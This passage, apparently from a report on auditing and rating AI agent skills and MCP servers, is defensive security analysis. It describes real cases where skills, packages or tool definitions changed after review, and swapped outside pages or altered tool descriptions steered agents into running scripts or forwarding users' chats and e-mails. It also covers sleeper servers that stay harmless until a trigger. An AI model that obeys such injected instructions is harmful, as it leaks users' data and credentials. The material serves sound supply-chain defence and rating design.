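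Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August and reported them. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories by 2 August, within twelve hours of the report. The harmful documents had been available for 22 days.

A check of the skills' documents between 5 and 10 July would have correctly found nothing wrong. Relying on that verdict from 11 July would have been dangerous, and users could not have detected the change from the listing's name. Comparing commits would have revealed a difference on 6 July, when the server code changed, and again on 11 July. A digest of a skill's folder would have stayed the same on 6 July and changed on 11 July if that folder received the new guide. Comparing commits would have given the earlier warning, but it would also have flagged every harmless edit to a large repository, and users who see a mismatch every day soon stop investigating.

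Some skills in the family also directed the agent to another skill, which pointed to the harmful guide. Such a skill could lead an agent to the malicious program without containing the command itself, so its own digest was of limited use, and the user would have needed a digest for every skill in the chain. Even in the folders with the guide, the main files described ordinary tasks, and the agent was to open the guide only if Paperclip needed installing. An audit limited to SKILL.md would have missed the command even after 11 July.

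By the time of the removal, the skills.sh counters for the family added up to more than 1.7 million installs. That total includes repeated installs by the same user and combines several skills that came from one repository and referred to one another, so it is not a number of victims. Zenity Labs don't know how many separate users were affected. Li and colleagues repeat the figure as "more than 1.7 million installations" without this caution. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells security for agents and used the case to promote a free scanning tool. That is a reason to treat the company's general claims with care, but the dates of the file changes come from the repository's own history, and archived snapshots of skills.sh support the trending position.

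The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Outside researchers spotted the first, published on 13 July, in under two hours, and the second, published on 20 July, within an hour. PyPI may be better guarded than skills.sh, since companies and independent researchers routinely watch it for malware and report what they find. The attacks also differed. The PyPI packages were harmful from their first upload, so a scan on arrival could catch them, whereas the skills turned harmful after six days on the registry. The packages contained program code, which scanners have analyzed for decades, while the skills contained a paragraph of installation advice. Three cases are too few to tell which of these differences explains the quick detection on PyPI. Both PyPI projects recorded downloads until 26 July, so detection didn't end the exposure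 at once.

### A harmful update under a new number

The Paperclip copies had no version number for users to compare. In an earlier case, from September 2025, the attacker published the harmful change under a new version number. The package, postmark-mcp, was an MCP server on npm that let an agent send e-mail through the commercial service Postmark. Koi, which discovered the problem, counted fifteen versions that worked as described. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing e-mail to an address the developer controlled.

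A rating of version 1.0.15 could have been accurate, and anyone who compared version numbers would have seen that it didn't cover 1.0.16. An installation pinned to 1.0.15 would never have received the line added in 1.0.16, but one set to take the newest version would have received it automatically.

The package's name was misleading from the start. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident. A company's name in a listing's title is not evidence that the company published it.

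Koi presents the case as a tool that had earned trust over a long period, and says that tools can be "completely legitimate for months". The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and that it was downloaded 1,643 times in total. A public warning appeared on 26 September. If 15 September was the date of the first version, the package was about eleven days old when the warning appeared, which would fit Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week. It would also mean that fifteen clean versions can be published within a few days, so a long list of releases is weak evidence of a long record. Koi describes its estimate of some 300 affected organisations as a guess, which assumes that a fifth of a week's downloads were in active use.

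The public warning about postmark-mcp is a good model for a rating because it names the versions it covers. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards. Someone who finds it on a machine can check the version number to see whether the warning applies. The entry doesn't certify that earlier versions are safe.

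The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but the copies on users' machines kept forwarding e-mail until someone uninstalled them. Users with no record of which version they had installed would have had to inspect each machine.

### An approval tied to a name

A user's approval of a component, like a registry's rating, can remain in force after the component changes. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes such a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The title is the flaw's number in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

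A project in Cursor can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server and, optionally, arguments for that command. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry, but it tied the approval only to the entry's name. If a colleague, or someone who had broken into the colleague's account, later replaced the command, Cursor ran the new one every time the user opened the project, without asking for approval again. Researchers at the security company Check Point demonstrated this by getting approval for a harmless command and then replacing it with one that gave them control of the machine.

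They reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. In that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggers the approval prompt again. Cursor now compares the entry's content and not just its name, which in effect moves it from the weakest identifier in the report-formatter table to nearly the strongest.

The attack did require write access to the shared project or to the user's files. How much that reduces the danger is a matter of judgement. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores, both out of ten. GitHub gave 7.2, assuming that an attacker needs high privileges, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave 8.8, assuming that low privileges are enough. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 4 August 2025.

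After the fix, Cursor asks the user again only when the text of a configuration entry changes, so it can miss a change in the code that the entry runs. If an entry starts postmark-mcp without giving a version, its text stays the same when the developer publishes 1.0.16, and the next start can bring in the new code without Cursor asking. To prevent this, the user would have to write an exact version into the entry. Moving to another version would then change the text, and Cursor would ask again.

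### Lock files

A lock file records exactly what an installer installed, so that a later installation can reproduce or verify it. Several skill installers now write one, and using it is usually the quickest way to carry out the second step of the procedure on a machine that already has the skill.

Vercel's installer keeps two lock files. The global file covers skills that a user installs for all projects and records each skill's repository, path, folder hash, and installation and update times, according to the documentation on Mintlify. The project file, skills-lock.json, belongs in the project's repository, where colleagues can share it. skills.sh's *npx-skills*, a skill that explains the installer to agents, lists four fields for each entry: source, source type, path and computedHash. Because none of these fields is a commit, a team that has only them can detect that the files on disk have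 changed since installation but has no exact address from which to fetch the old ones.

The record can also disappear. The installer's update system needs version 3 of the global lock file, and Mintlify warns that the installer wipes an older file as soon as it reads it. The user then has to reinstall each skill to create a new record. Because the installer works from a repository, reinstalling can bring in newer files, and the old hash needed to detect the difference is gone. Anyone upgrading from an old version can keep the old hashes by saving a copy of the lock file first.

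The web framework project Astro has built a skill installer called rosie. Astro's *docs/lockfile* shows one line for each skill, listing the branch or tag, the commit, the installation time and the word "pin" or "auto". A skill marked "auto" moves to the latest tagged version when the user runs the update command. The marking therefore shows whether the next update can replace the rated version, which most rating pages omit.

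A lock file records the version that was installed, which may not be the version the auditor examined. The user who installs report-formatter on 12 March gets a lock file with the digest beginning e913, and that file then protects the unrated version against change. The lock file becomes evidence about the rating only when someone compares its digest with the one on the rating, or recomputes both digests by the same method and compares the results.

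### Automatic updates

If a plugin's publisher has declared a version string, Claude Code uses it to decide whether there is a new version. Anthropic's documentation warns that existing users keep their old copy if a publisher replaces an archive and its digest but forgets to raise the version number. Suppose report-formatter were a Claude Code plugin and its author had done this on 9 March. A user who installed it on 5 March would still have the rated files, and one who installed it on 12 March would have the changed ones. Both would see 1.4.2 in their plugin list. A publisher who declares no version number avoids this problem, because Claude Code then uses the archive's digest as the version.

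In Claude Code, automatic plugin updates are on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and off for community and third-party ones. When they are on, Claude Code refreshes the copies on disk after a session starts, but the running session keeps the versions it has already loaded. Until the plugins are reloaded, the files on disk may therefore be newer than the instructions the agent is following. Anyone computing a digest during that time should reload the plugins first, so that they check the same files the agent is using.

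Anthropic's community marketplace comes closest to automatically matching the rating to the version installed. Its plugins have passed automated screening, and Anthropic pins each one to a specific commit in the catalogue. According to a mirrored copy of Anthropic's README for the marketplace, an installation always resolves to the commit that passed the scan, not to the newest one in the author's repository. If so, a line the author changes on 9 March would not reach a user who installs on 12 March unless Anthropic had scanned the new commit and moved the pin in between.

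However, the owner of such a catalogue controls its pins. A user can subscribe to a particular branch or tag of a marketplace but can't pin the catalogue itself to a commit. If the owner moves a plugin's pin to a new commit, the user's next update installs that commit. This is acceptable if the owner re-checks each new commit, as Anthropic says it does, but otherwise a pinned entry gives less protection than it seems to.

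Cursor works in a similar way but shows its users less. On the company's forum, in *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary*, Msusu asked whether a plugin's author could push new instructions into an existing installation without consent. According to the reply, Cursor picks up reviewed updates automatically, when the user returns to the window or at a periodic check, and pins the installed version internally to a commit. A reply in another thread, *Plugin Update & Version Management*, confirmed that no screen showed users which version they had. The commit identifier they would need to match a rating to their version appeared only as the name of a folder in Cursor's cache, where few people will look.

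### What pinning costs

Pinning an installation blocks security fixes as well as harmful updates. For example, everyone who stayed on Cursor version 1.2.4 or earlier to avoid unexpected changes kept an editor with a flaw that let it run a replaced command without prompting the user. Cursor is the host program, not a component, but a pinned skill with a vulnerable script or an outdated library has the same problem. The skill's Pass may still match its digest even after attacks on it are widely known.

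One compromise is to wait for a fixed period before accepting any update, in the hope that someone else will find the malicious ones first. In the cases above, two days would have been ample for the two PyPI packages. Two weeks would have been enough for postmark-mcp, if The Hacker News has the upload date right, but not for the Paperclip skills, which stayed up for 22 days after they turned harmful. Waiting also works only if someone else installs or examines the new version during the delay and discovers the harm.

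The delay holds back good updates for just as long. Cursor released its fix on 29 July 2025, and Charikov and colleagues published their account of the attack on 5 August. A user with a two-week delay would have updated on 12 August, after a week in which anyone could read how the attack worked.

It makes more sense to move a pin deliberately. The user, or someone in the organisation, follows the component's security notices, and when a new version appears, compares its commit with the pinned one and reads the lines that changed. For a skill a few pages long, this may take minutes. A reader who knew that postmark-mcp had no reason to copy anyone in on emails would have noticed the single line that did so in version 1.0.16. For a component with dozens of dependencies, reading every change is unrealistic, so the user has to rely on a new scan of the new version, with all the limits of such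 scans. In either case, the old rating applies only to the old digest, and the user moves the pin only after the new version has itself been checked.

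## Components whose instructions arrive at run time

A digest doesn't cover text that the agent reads from elsewhere while it works, and many components depend on such text. SiliconANGLE reports that more than 17,800 public AI add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, drew instructions from outside sources that nobody had verified. The count comes from AIR, a security company that sells a product for this problem. An unverified source isn't necessarily hostile, but if a rating of one of these add-ons covers only the package, it leaves out some of the instructions the agent follows.

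How much an auditor can examine depends on where the part missing from the component is kept. If a skill sends the agent to a web page, the auditor can read the page and save a copy. If a remote MCP server sends its tool definitions at each connection, the auditor can record the definitions sent on a given day. If the operator changes the program behind those definitions, an outside auditor cannot read the change.

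### A skill that sends the agent to an outside page

In June 2026 AIR published an experiment on what happens when someone replaces such a page after the check. Its researchers wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, meant to design a promotional web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. In the skill, they instructed the agent to set up Stitch by following the documentation at an outside address that contained the product's name but belonged to AIR.

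The Hacker News reports that the address first led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those used by skills.sh. AIR got the skill accepted into a popular collection on GitHub and advertised it on Instagram. After many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. The skill's files stayed the same throughout, so their digest would have matched before and after the replacement.

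AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* both point out that nobody has independently confirmed this. AIR made the claim in a write-up that also promoted a skill marketplace it was launching, and it sells what it calls a firewall for agents, which evaluates skills.

Claude Marketplaces' public counter shows 25,400 installs of *brand-landingpage* and skills.sh's shows 27,500, though neither counter is dated. Both numbers are close to AIR's figure, but an install doesn't show that an agent followed the replaced page. According to The Hacker News, AIR counted the email addresses that its script sent back. If so, and if the counters caught most installations, the script ran for nearly every copy, which would be a remarkably high rate. People may also have installed the skill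 by routes that the counters miss, so the counters can't confirm or rule out AIR's figure.

The evidence for the experiment's method is stronger than the evidence for its scale. Three months later, Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined what the experiment had left on GitHub. The skill's main file was still public, as were the request to add the skill to the collection and the review of that request. Hoppe found no malicious code in the file, and its documentation links led to a domain that is not Google's. These records cannot show what the outside page contained in June or how many agents followed it.

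Hoppe also observes that an honest author might have written the same set-up steps for a new tool that changes often. This makes the skill hard to rate. If a scanner flagged every reference to outside documentation, it would flag many skills written by honest authors.

Two published ratings show how auditors dealt with the address. Skillstore's *brand-landingpage* rated the skill "Low Risk" on 23 May, after a scan of four files and 841 lines. A language model reviewed 295 automated findings and dismissed most of them, including colour codes that a pattern search had mistaken for weak cryptography. It listed the outside addresses as a low-risk issue but described them as legitimate documentation links. Tessl's *brand-landingpage* shows "Passed", with no findings from Snyk's scan, although Snyk's scale covers the problem with a medium-level finding for skills that fetch untrusted content. Tessl's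 page gives no scan date or digest, so a reader can't tell whether the scan came before or after AIR's disclosure.

An auditor could have avoided part of this failure in May by looking up where Google hosts Stitch and seeing that the skill's links went somewhere else. But nobody outside AIR could have foreseen that the page would later be replaced. Even if the domain had been Google's, the page could have changed after the check.

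On 23 May, a rating could truthfully have certified only that the auditor found no harmful instructions in the four files, that the files send the agent to a named outside address for set-up instructions, and that the page at that address was harmless when the auditor read it. Rating the whole skill "Low Risk" goes beyond those findings.

The author can allow a stronger claim by copying the documentation into the package, because the digest then covers the copy and the agent reads the same text as the auditor. The copy will go out of date, though, which is a drawback with a young tool like Stitch. If the copied guide tells the agent to install a software library, the author also has to name an exact version of that library.

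When the content has to stay outside the package, the package can include a digest of what the agent should receive. A program then fetches the content, computes its digest and rejects anything that doesn't match. This works well for a script or an archive, which should be identical every time, but badly for a web page, where even a new date in the footer causes a mismatch. The host or a separate program has to do the checking, because the model may not follow an instruction in SKILL.md to compare digests.

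The host can also restrict the agent to a list of approved addresses. This would have stopped brand-landingpage if the list had contained only Google's domain for Stitch, but not if someone had built the list from the skill's own links. Approving an address doesn't stop its content from changing. The Hacker News notes that, for this reason, Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch from outside addresses. If neither the author nor the host has prevented the content from changing, the rating should give the address and mark what it returns as not assessed.

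### When an address changes hands

AIR owned its domain from the start, but an honest author's link can become dangerous too. If the domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can register it and answer every request from components that still use it.

*Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), written for The Hacker News by a researcher at the security vendor OX Security, covers 15,465 MCP servers listed in five registries, which shared 5,095 distinct hostnames. Roughly 117 of the hostnames (2.3 per cent) no longer resolved, meaning that a lookup found no machine. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for 4 to 12 dollars a year. That is about one hostname in 850, but a buyer of one of these domains would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the server, under a name that its users had already approved.

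AIR reports far more cases among skills. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, the company found 925 live skills that took dependencies or prompts from dead links, registered those links, and gained control of roughly 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. Sequoia has invested in AIR, so its account is not independent confirmation. The 134,000 also seems to be a count of installations, which may include skills that nobody uses and that therefore never contact the dead links.

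*Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that domains authors had written into files as stand-ins for real addresses now redirected to scams. The domains appeared in 349 skills and some 359,000 files on GitHub. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that the site treats some visitors differently from others, so an auditor who opened such a link might have seen nothing wrong.

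An auditor has no fixed address to check when a skill tells the agent to search the web. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит*, describes another AIR study, which tried about 2,000 queries typical of AI assistants and looked at some 6,500 sites. It found 36 domains that a search engine still listed although nobody owned them. AIR gave no evidence that attackers had used such domains on a large scale, but buying lapsed names is routine. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* cites the security firm Infoblox, which found that buyers bought about 65,000 expired names a day between January and June 2026, or nearly a fifth of all new registrations. Many buyers want the visitors and search ranking that come with an old name.

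An auditor can record when a domain was first registered and when the current registration runs out. If the registration lapses and someone registers the domain again, the public record normally shows a new creation date, so the auditor can see that the earlier verdict no longer applies. This doesn't help if the owner sells the domain before it expires, because the creation date stays the same.

### Tool definitions that a server can change

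A user of a remote MCP server has no package to compare with a registry's copy. The client fetches the tool definitions at run time with a `tools/list` request, and the model reads whatever the server returns. Security writers call it a "rug pull", a term borrowed from investment fraud, when a server presents harmless tools for approval and changes them afterwards.

Under the protocol's 2025 specification, a server can declare that it will notify clients when its list of tools changes, and a client that receives the notification can request the list again. The notification doesn't describe the change, and a dishonest operator can skip the notification and return new definitions at the next request. The specification also recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show what the agent is about to send, but it doesn't require a new approval when a tool's description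 changes. *MCP rug pull*, by PolicyLayer, a vendor that filters tool calls, likewise finds no built-in mechanism for re-approval.

PolicyLayer describes an April 2025 demonstration in which the security firm Invariant Labs built a server that offered a random fact of the day. The second time the server started, it sent a different definition, which steered the agent into using the user's WhatsApp server to forward their chat history to the attacker's number. Nobody had altered the WhatsApp server, so a favourable rating of it would have remained accurate while the chats leaked through it. Rating servers one at a time can't rule out harm from using them together.

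As of April 2026, PolicyLayer had found no named victim of such a change in real use. It excludes postmark-mcp because, it says, the package was compromised on first install, but this conflicts with Koi's account of fifteen clean versions. A better reason to treat that case separately is that the harmful line came in a new package version, not in a changed definition.

Invariant Labs tested its server with Cursor and said that the attack would work with any client that stores approvals and doesn't check for changed tool definitions. Cursor changed its approval rules three months after the test, so the test doesn't establish how Cursor behaves now. The new rules depend on the text of the configuration entry. For a remote server, that entry may be little more than an address, which stays the same when the operator rewrites a tool's description. Users can test their own client with a harmless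 server by approving a tool, editing its description, reconnecting and seeing whether the client prompts for approval again.

An auditor who rates a remote server's tools can truthfully claim to have found no harmful instructions in the definitions the server sent on a given date. To make this claim usable, the auditor should publish the full definitions with a digest and state what kind of account was used to connect. The rating no longer applies once the server sends different definitions, but the user will notice the change only if a program compares them with the published ones.

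### Trust-on-first-use pinning

Such programs exist. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* presents a free tool called mcp-context-protector, which runs between the client and the server. It uses trust-on-first-use pinning, a method long familiar from SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers. SSH remembers a server's key from the first connection and warns the user if a different one appears later. Applied to tool definitions, the method works as follows:

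1. At the first connection, the program requests the definitions and records the name, description and input format of every tool.
2. The user reads the definitions and approves them.
3. At each later connection, the program requests the definitions again and compares them with the record.
4. If they match, the agent can call the tools. If anything differs, the program blocks the calls and asks the user.
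5. If the user accepts the new definitions, they replace the old record. Otherwise the block stays.

A digest is enough for the comparison in the third step, but the program should also keep the full text so that it can show the user which words changed. The following example uses an invented server that looks up exchange rates.

| Date | Definition the server sends | What the server's code does | Result |
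|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Returns the exchange rate for two currencies | Returns the rate | No earlier record; the user approves |
| 2 March | The same | The same | Match; the agent can call the tool |
| 3 March | Also asks for the user's recent messages | Stores the messages | Mismatch; the program blocks the tool and the user refuses |
| 4 March | The original definition again | Returns the rate and sells a record of each query | Match; the agent can call the tool |

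Pinning stops the change on 3 March but not the one on 4 March, because it compares only the definitions. It also doesn't check the server's answers, which the model reads as text and which can contain instructions too. If the operator changes a definition in the middle of a session, a program that compares definitions only when it connects will miss the change until it next connects.

The first connection is another weak point. If the definition had been harmful on 1 March and the user had approved it without noticing, the program would have recorded it as the standard for every later comparison. A published rating can help because the user can compare the first definitions received with those the auditor examined. This comparison would also expose a server that sends auditors one set of definitions and users another. But legitimate servers may offer different tools to different accounts,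 so a separate digest for each tool is more useful than one for the whole list.

Harmless edits also trigger the block. An operator who corrects a spelling mistake in a description interrupts every user who has pinned it, and frequent prompts can make users careless, just as frequent commit mismatches can.

Trail of Bits also uses the term for recording a server's certificate or cryptographic fingerprint, which is closer to what SSH does. A match indicates the agent has reached the same server as before, but the server may still be sending different tools.

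### Signed and versioned definitions

Pinning shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. In June 2025 Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed ETDI, an extension to MCP that would add this information. According to PolicyLayer's summary, ETDI has three parts: cryptographic signatures on tool definitions, versions that nobody can alter after publication, and permissions granted through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account.

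The provider signs a definition by running the definition's exact text through a calculation that uses a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result, and the check fails if a single character of the definition has changed. Because published versions can't change, a provider who wants a new description has to issue a new version and sign it. The client can then recognise the new version and ask the user to approve it. A rating could refer to version 1.2 of a tool as signed by a particular company, much as it refers to an exact version of a package.

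Signatures would also help with lapsed domains. A stranger who buys the domain gets the address but not the former owner's secret key, so the stranger's definitions would fail the check. Signatures don't protect against a provider who signs a harmful definition, or against someone who steals the key. A valid signature only identifies the key that signed the text, so someone still has to judge whether the text is safe.

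Trail of Bits lists ETDI as a proposed extension, and the protocol's current rules still let a server's tools change over time. An auditor therefore can't assume that a server signs its tool definitions. If the server does sign them, the rating can give the version and the signer; otherwise, it has to cite the auditor's own dated copy of the definitions.

### New code behind the same definitions

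A signature on a definition doesn't cover the program it describes. In the exchange-rate example, the operator began selling users' queries on 4 March without changing the description. Nothing that reached the user's machine would have revealed the change.

OX Security points out that a remote server can run code entirely different from what its public repository shows. An auditor who reads the repository can rate the code at a particular commit, but has no evidence that the server runs that commit. The Hacker News article reports that an operator could also start the server at one address and later send the traffic somewhere else, and that 15.6 per cent of the hostnames resolved to infrastructure outside the United States. About 0.45 per cent of the hostnames, or some 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which connect the public internet to a personal computer whose owner could replace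 the program between two calls.

An auditor can still test a server from outside by sending it requests and examining the answers. Suppose that a server gives a harmful answer to one call in a hundred, at random. The chance that at least one of n test calls exposes it is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A hundred calls would expose the server with a probability of about 63 per cent, and three hundred with about 95 per cent. But this calculation assumes that a harmful answer is equally likely in test calls and ordinary calls, and an attacker has good reason to make it less likely in tests. PolicyLayer describes "sleeper" servers, which behave harmlessly until a certain date, number of calls or signal from the operator. No number of tests before then would expose them. Such tests also can't detect a server that answers correctly but secretly keeps a copy of the questions.

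The auditor can therefore truthfully claim only that, on a stated date, the server answered a stated set of test calls as its definitions describe. The auditor should also state that they did not examine the code the server runs. If they also reviewed a public repository, that result belongs in a separate statement that names the commit reviewed.

Some providers also offer their server as a program that users can run themselves. The user can then install an exact version, and the auditor can read the same code. If the local program forwards requests to the provider's online service, that service remains unexamined.

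A list of approved addresses offers little protection here, because the altered program runs at an address the user has already approved. Limiting what the agent may send to the server is more useful, because the operator can't misuse data it never receives. These limits reduce the damage the server could do but provide no evidence about its code, so the rating should still mark that code as not assessed, even if the server's tool definitions have passed.

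## Wording a rating so that it answers one question

No auditor can defend a plain yes to the question "Is this skill safe?", because the answer depends on the user's data, the host and whatever the skill fetches later. An auditor can answer the narrower question of whether a specific checker, applying specific rules, found any of a specific set of problems in these exact files on a given date. A well-worded rating shows readers which question the auditor asked, but many labels on registry pages give only the answer and leave readers to guess.

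### The fields of a precise rating

A rating needs a separate field for each part of the narrower question. Readers also need to know what the auditor left out, when the result expires and where the auditor would announce a withdrawal. The examples below describe report-formatter 1.4.2 and use an invented auditor and scanner.

| Field | Example | False reading that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Object and digest | report-formatter 1.4.2, all files, digest beginning 5f2a | "This covers whatever the registry lists under that name today." |
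| Property checked | Sends the user's data to an outside address | "The auditor looked for every kind of harm." |
| Method and its version | ScanTool 3.2, rules of 20 February, then one human reviewer | "Any other check would have given the same result." |
| Date | 1 March 2026 | "The auditor knew about problems discovered since." |
| Result | Not found | "The auditor proved that there is no problem." |
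| What was not examined | Software libraries, behaviour in use | "A risk that nobody mentions isn't there." |
| Expiry | 31 March 2026 | "An old pass is as good as a new one." |
| Issuer | Example Auditors | "The registry showing the badge did the check." |
| Place for withdrawals | Example Auditors' notice page | "I've heard nothing, so the rating still stands." |

A rating should name the property it covers in a full phrase, because "security audit" can mean many things. OpenClaw says a ClawHub audit mainly checks coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, summary, metadata, requested authority and content match what users would reasonably expect. A skill that openly offers to delete old files could do well on coherence, but a user may want to know whether it might delete the wrong files.

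The method matters because the same verdict can rest on very different evidence. A program that checks mathematical proofs can establish a theorem under stated assumptions, while a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, can show only that it observed no failure during a particular series of tests. Either tool might print "passed". *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for auditing private source code, therefore gives verdicts no universal meaning and publishes the audit's configuration next to the verdict.

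The method field should also describe the check that ran, which may differ from the one the auditor designed. *Preflight* (2026) describes a research system that rates software as clean, suspicious or malicious and can use GPT-5.4 to weigh the evidence. In tests on five past incidents, every request to the model exceeded its size limits, so a fixed rule decided all five verdicts, and a label reading "reviewed by GPT-5.4" would have been false each time. Under that rule, two critical findings about what the software can do mean malicious, one means suspicious and none means clean, unless a critical finding from the file scan overrides this.

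Finally, each rating needs its own identifier. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) describes a model for exchanging this kind of evidence between organisations, in which every statement has a stable identifier that a later challenge can refer to. Suppose an auditor checks the same files twice under different rules and then withdraws one of the results. Both ratings have the same digest, so only an identifier shows which one the auditor withdrew.

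### Three published ratings

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *ai-agents* (2026), on skills.sh, gives the skill of that name a "Pass" and the risk level Safe. agentskill.sh's *skills-audit* (2026) gives a different skill 60 out of 100 and lists four issues with their line numbers. ClawHub's *AIR SDK* warns of "suspicious patterns" in a skill by Arcede (not the security company AIR) that helps agents use websites. Below that warning, VirusTotal rates the skill Benign, while OpenClaw rates it Suspicious with medium confidence.

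| Field | Gen, on skills.sh | agentskill.sh | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Name only | Name only | Name and version 1.0.0 |
| Digest | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Property checked | Partly, through tags such as NO_CODE | Partly, through threat categories | Present, under five headings |
| Method and its version | Missing | Missing | Names of the two checkers, no versions |
| Date | 9 March 2026, 12:04 pm | 8 March 2026 | Missing |
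| Result | Pass, Safe | 60/100, four issues | Benign and Suspicious |
| What was not examined | Missing | Missing | Partly |
| Expiry | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Issuer | Present | Present | Present |
| Place for withdrawals | Missing | Missing | Missing |

ClawHub is the most open about the limits of its warning. It tells users that the set-up command will fetch and run code from npm, and that they can't verify the maker's claim never to send personal data from the skill alone. But the warning has no date, so users can't tell whether the check came before or after any change to that npm code.

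ClawHub has published fuller records. ClawHub's *clawnedhub* (2026) gives the version, the date and time, the model used for the verdict and the model's confidence. It has no digest, although ClawHub computes one for every bundle. It also includes advice for users who want stronger guarantees to read the rest of one script, especially the function that uploads files. This suggests that the model had not fully assessed that part of the script, and the record should list it under "not examined" rather than in a paragraph of advice. ClawHub's *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, a newer audit, separates the scanners' results more clearly, but its text gives no version, date or digest.

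A rating can include an identifier without cluttering the page. In its listing of a Cisco repository, Tessl shows a seven-character commit identifier beside each scan result, so a user can find the files that the scan covered.

In plain words, Gen's pass would read:

On 9 March 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub examined a copy of the ai-agents skill and found only text and settings, with no program code or links to outside downloads. Gen rated the skill safe, but its rating does not identify the version, list the problems Gen looked for in the written instructions, or give an expiry date.

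The rewritten version shows a gap that "Pass" hides. All of Gen's published findings concern code and downloads, but a skill acts mainly through its written instructions. Gen may well have checked the instructions too, but a reader can't tell from the rating.

### "Nothing found" and "safe"

The label on a scanner's output can imply more safety than the scanner's documentation supports. The documentation for Cisco's *Skill Scanner* warns that the tool "does not certify security" and that a scan without findings does not guarantee a safe skill. Yet the scanner returns a value named `is_safe` to other programs. According to a note in the same documentation, this value means only that the scan found no problem of high or critical severity. A programmer who builds a registry page on that value without reading the note could put a green "safe" badge on a skill with a medium-severity finding. JFrog's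 *Scanning AI Agent Skills* also equates safety with a lack of findings in its results table, which describes safe skills as those with "No vulnerabilities detected".

Tessl's listing shows how much "no findings" can differ from "safe". Cisco wrote many of the skills in that repository as test cases for its own scanner, and sorted them into folders by the danger they represent. Tessl marks some of them "Critical" and others "Passed", with no findings. One that passed, calendar-sync-helper, is in the folder for skills that leak data. Another contains the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately detect so that users can check that the programs work. Passing it endangers nobody, but it shows that the scan either did not check for known malware files or did not check the right place. Beneath "Passed", Tessl prints "No findings from the security scan", which is accurate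 for every skill that passed, although calling them all safe would not be.

The opposite error is to read every finding as proof of malice. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), the source of the 26.1 per cent figure for vulnerable skills, presents its flags as "patterns warranting review". It estimates that 86.7 per cent of its flags were correct and that they covered 82.5 per cent of the vulnerable skills. A badge reading "vulnerable" would therefore be wrong for about one flagged skill in eight, and a badge reading "malicious" would be wrong for many more.

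### "Unknown" and "absent"

A blank on a rating can mean that the auditor checked and found nothing, or that nobody checked. ClawHub's audit pages have failed to distinguish the two. While its documentation still listed VirusTotal as part of the audit, OpenClaw explained that the page would show "No VirusTotal findings" when ClawHub had no count of antivirus results to summarise. A user would naturally take this to mean that VirusTotal had examined the skill and found it clean.

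Some verdicts contain the same confusion. ClawHub's *Moltcops Skill* (2026) rates a security scanner benign with medium confidence, although, according to its summary, the reviewing model could not fully verify what the bundled script does when it runs. The review includes a suggestion that the user open the script and search for network calls. "Benign" here means that the description looked consistent and the script's behaviour remained unknown. In another record, ClawHub notes that its pattern scanner had no code files to analyse because the skill consists of instructions that fetch and run an npm package. Zero findings from that scanner would be correct but would give the user no information about the code that runs.

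Designers of data formats have also had to distinguish "none" from "not checked". SLSA, a framework for software supply-chain security, has a field that counts a product's dependencies by how well someone has verified them. An empty field means the product has no dependencies, while a missing field means the verifier makes no claim about them. SLSA needs to state this rule explicitly because other formats follow different ones. For example, in-toto, a related standard, treats one of its optional fields the same whether it is missing or empty. A program that applied in-toto's rule to the SLSA field would take a missing field to mean that the product has no dependencies.

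A rating can give every item one of four fixed values: "found", "not found", "could not determine" or "not examined". A program should treat a missing item as "not examined". On a page for people, a dash is a poor substitute for any of these values. Several skills in Tessl's listing have only a dash where others have a security result, so readers can't tell whether a scan is pending, has failed or was never started.

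### The rating for report-formatter 1.4.2

With every field filled in, the notice for people fits into two sentences:

> On 1 March 2026, Example Auditors checked the files of report-formatter 1.4.2 (digest 5f2a…) using ScanTool 3.2 and one human reviewer. They found nothing that sends the user's data to an outside address. They did not run the skill or examine the software libraries it uses. The result expires on 31 March unless they withdraw it sooner on their notice page.

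The record for programs holds the same information in separate fields:

```json
{
  "ratingId": "EA-0142",
  "issuer": "Example Auditors",
  "object": "acme/report-formatter 1.4.2",
  "digest": {"sha256": "5f2a..."},
  "digestCovers": "all files in the skill's folder",
  "property": "sends the user's data to an outside address",
  "method": "ScanTool 3.2, rules of 2026-02-20; one reviewer",
  "checkedOn": "2026-03-01",
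  "result": "not found",
  "linksToLiveContent": "not found",
  "libraries": "not examined",
  "behaviourInUse": "not examined",
  "expires": "2026-03-31",
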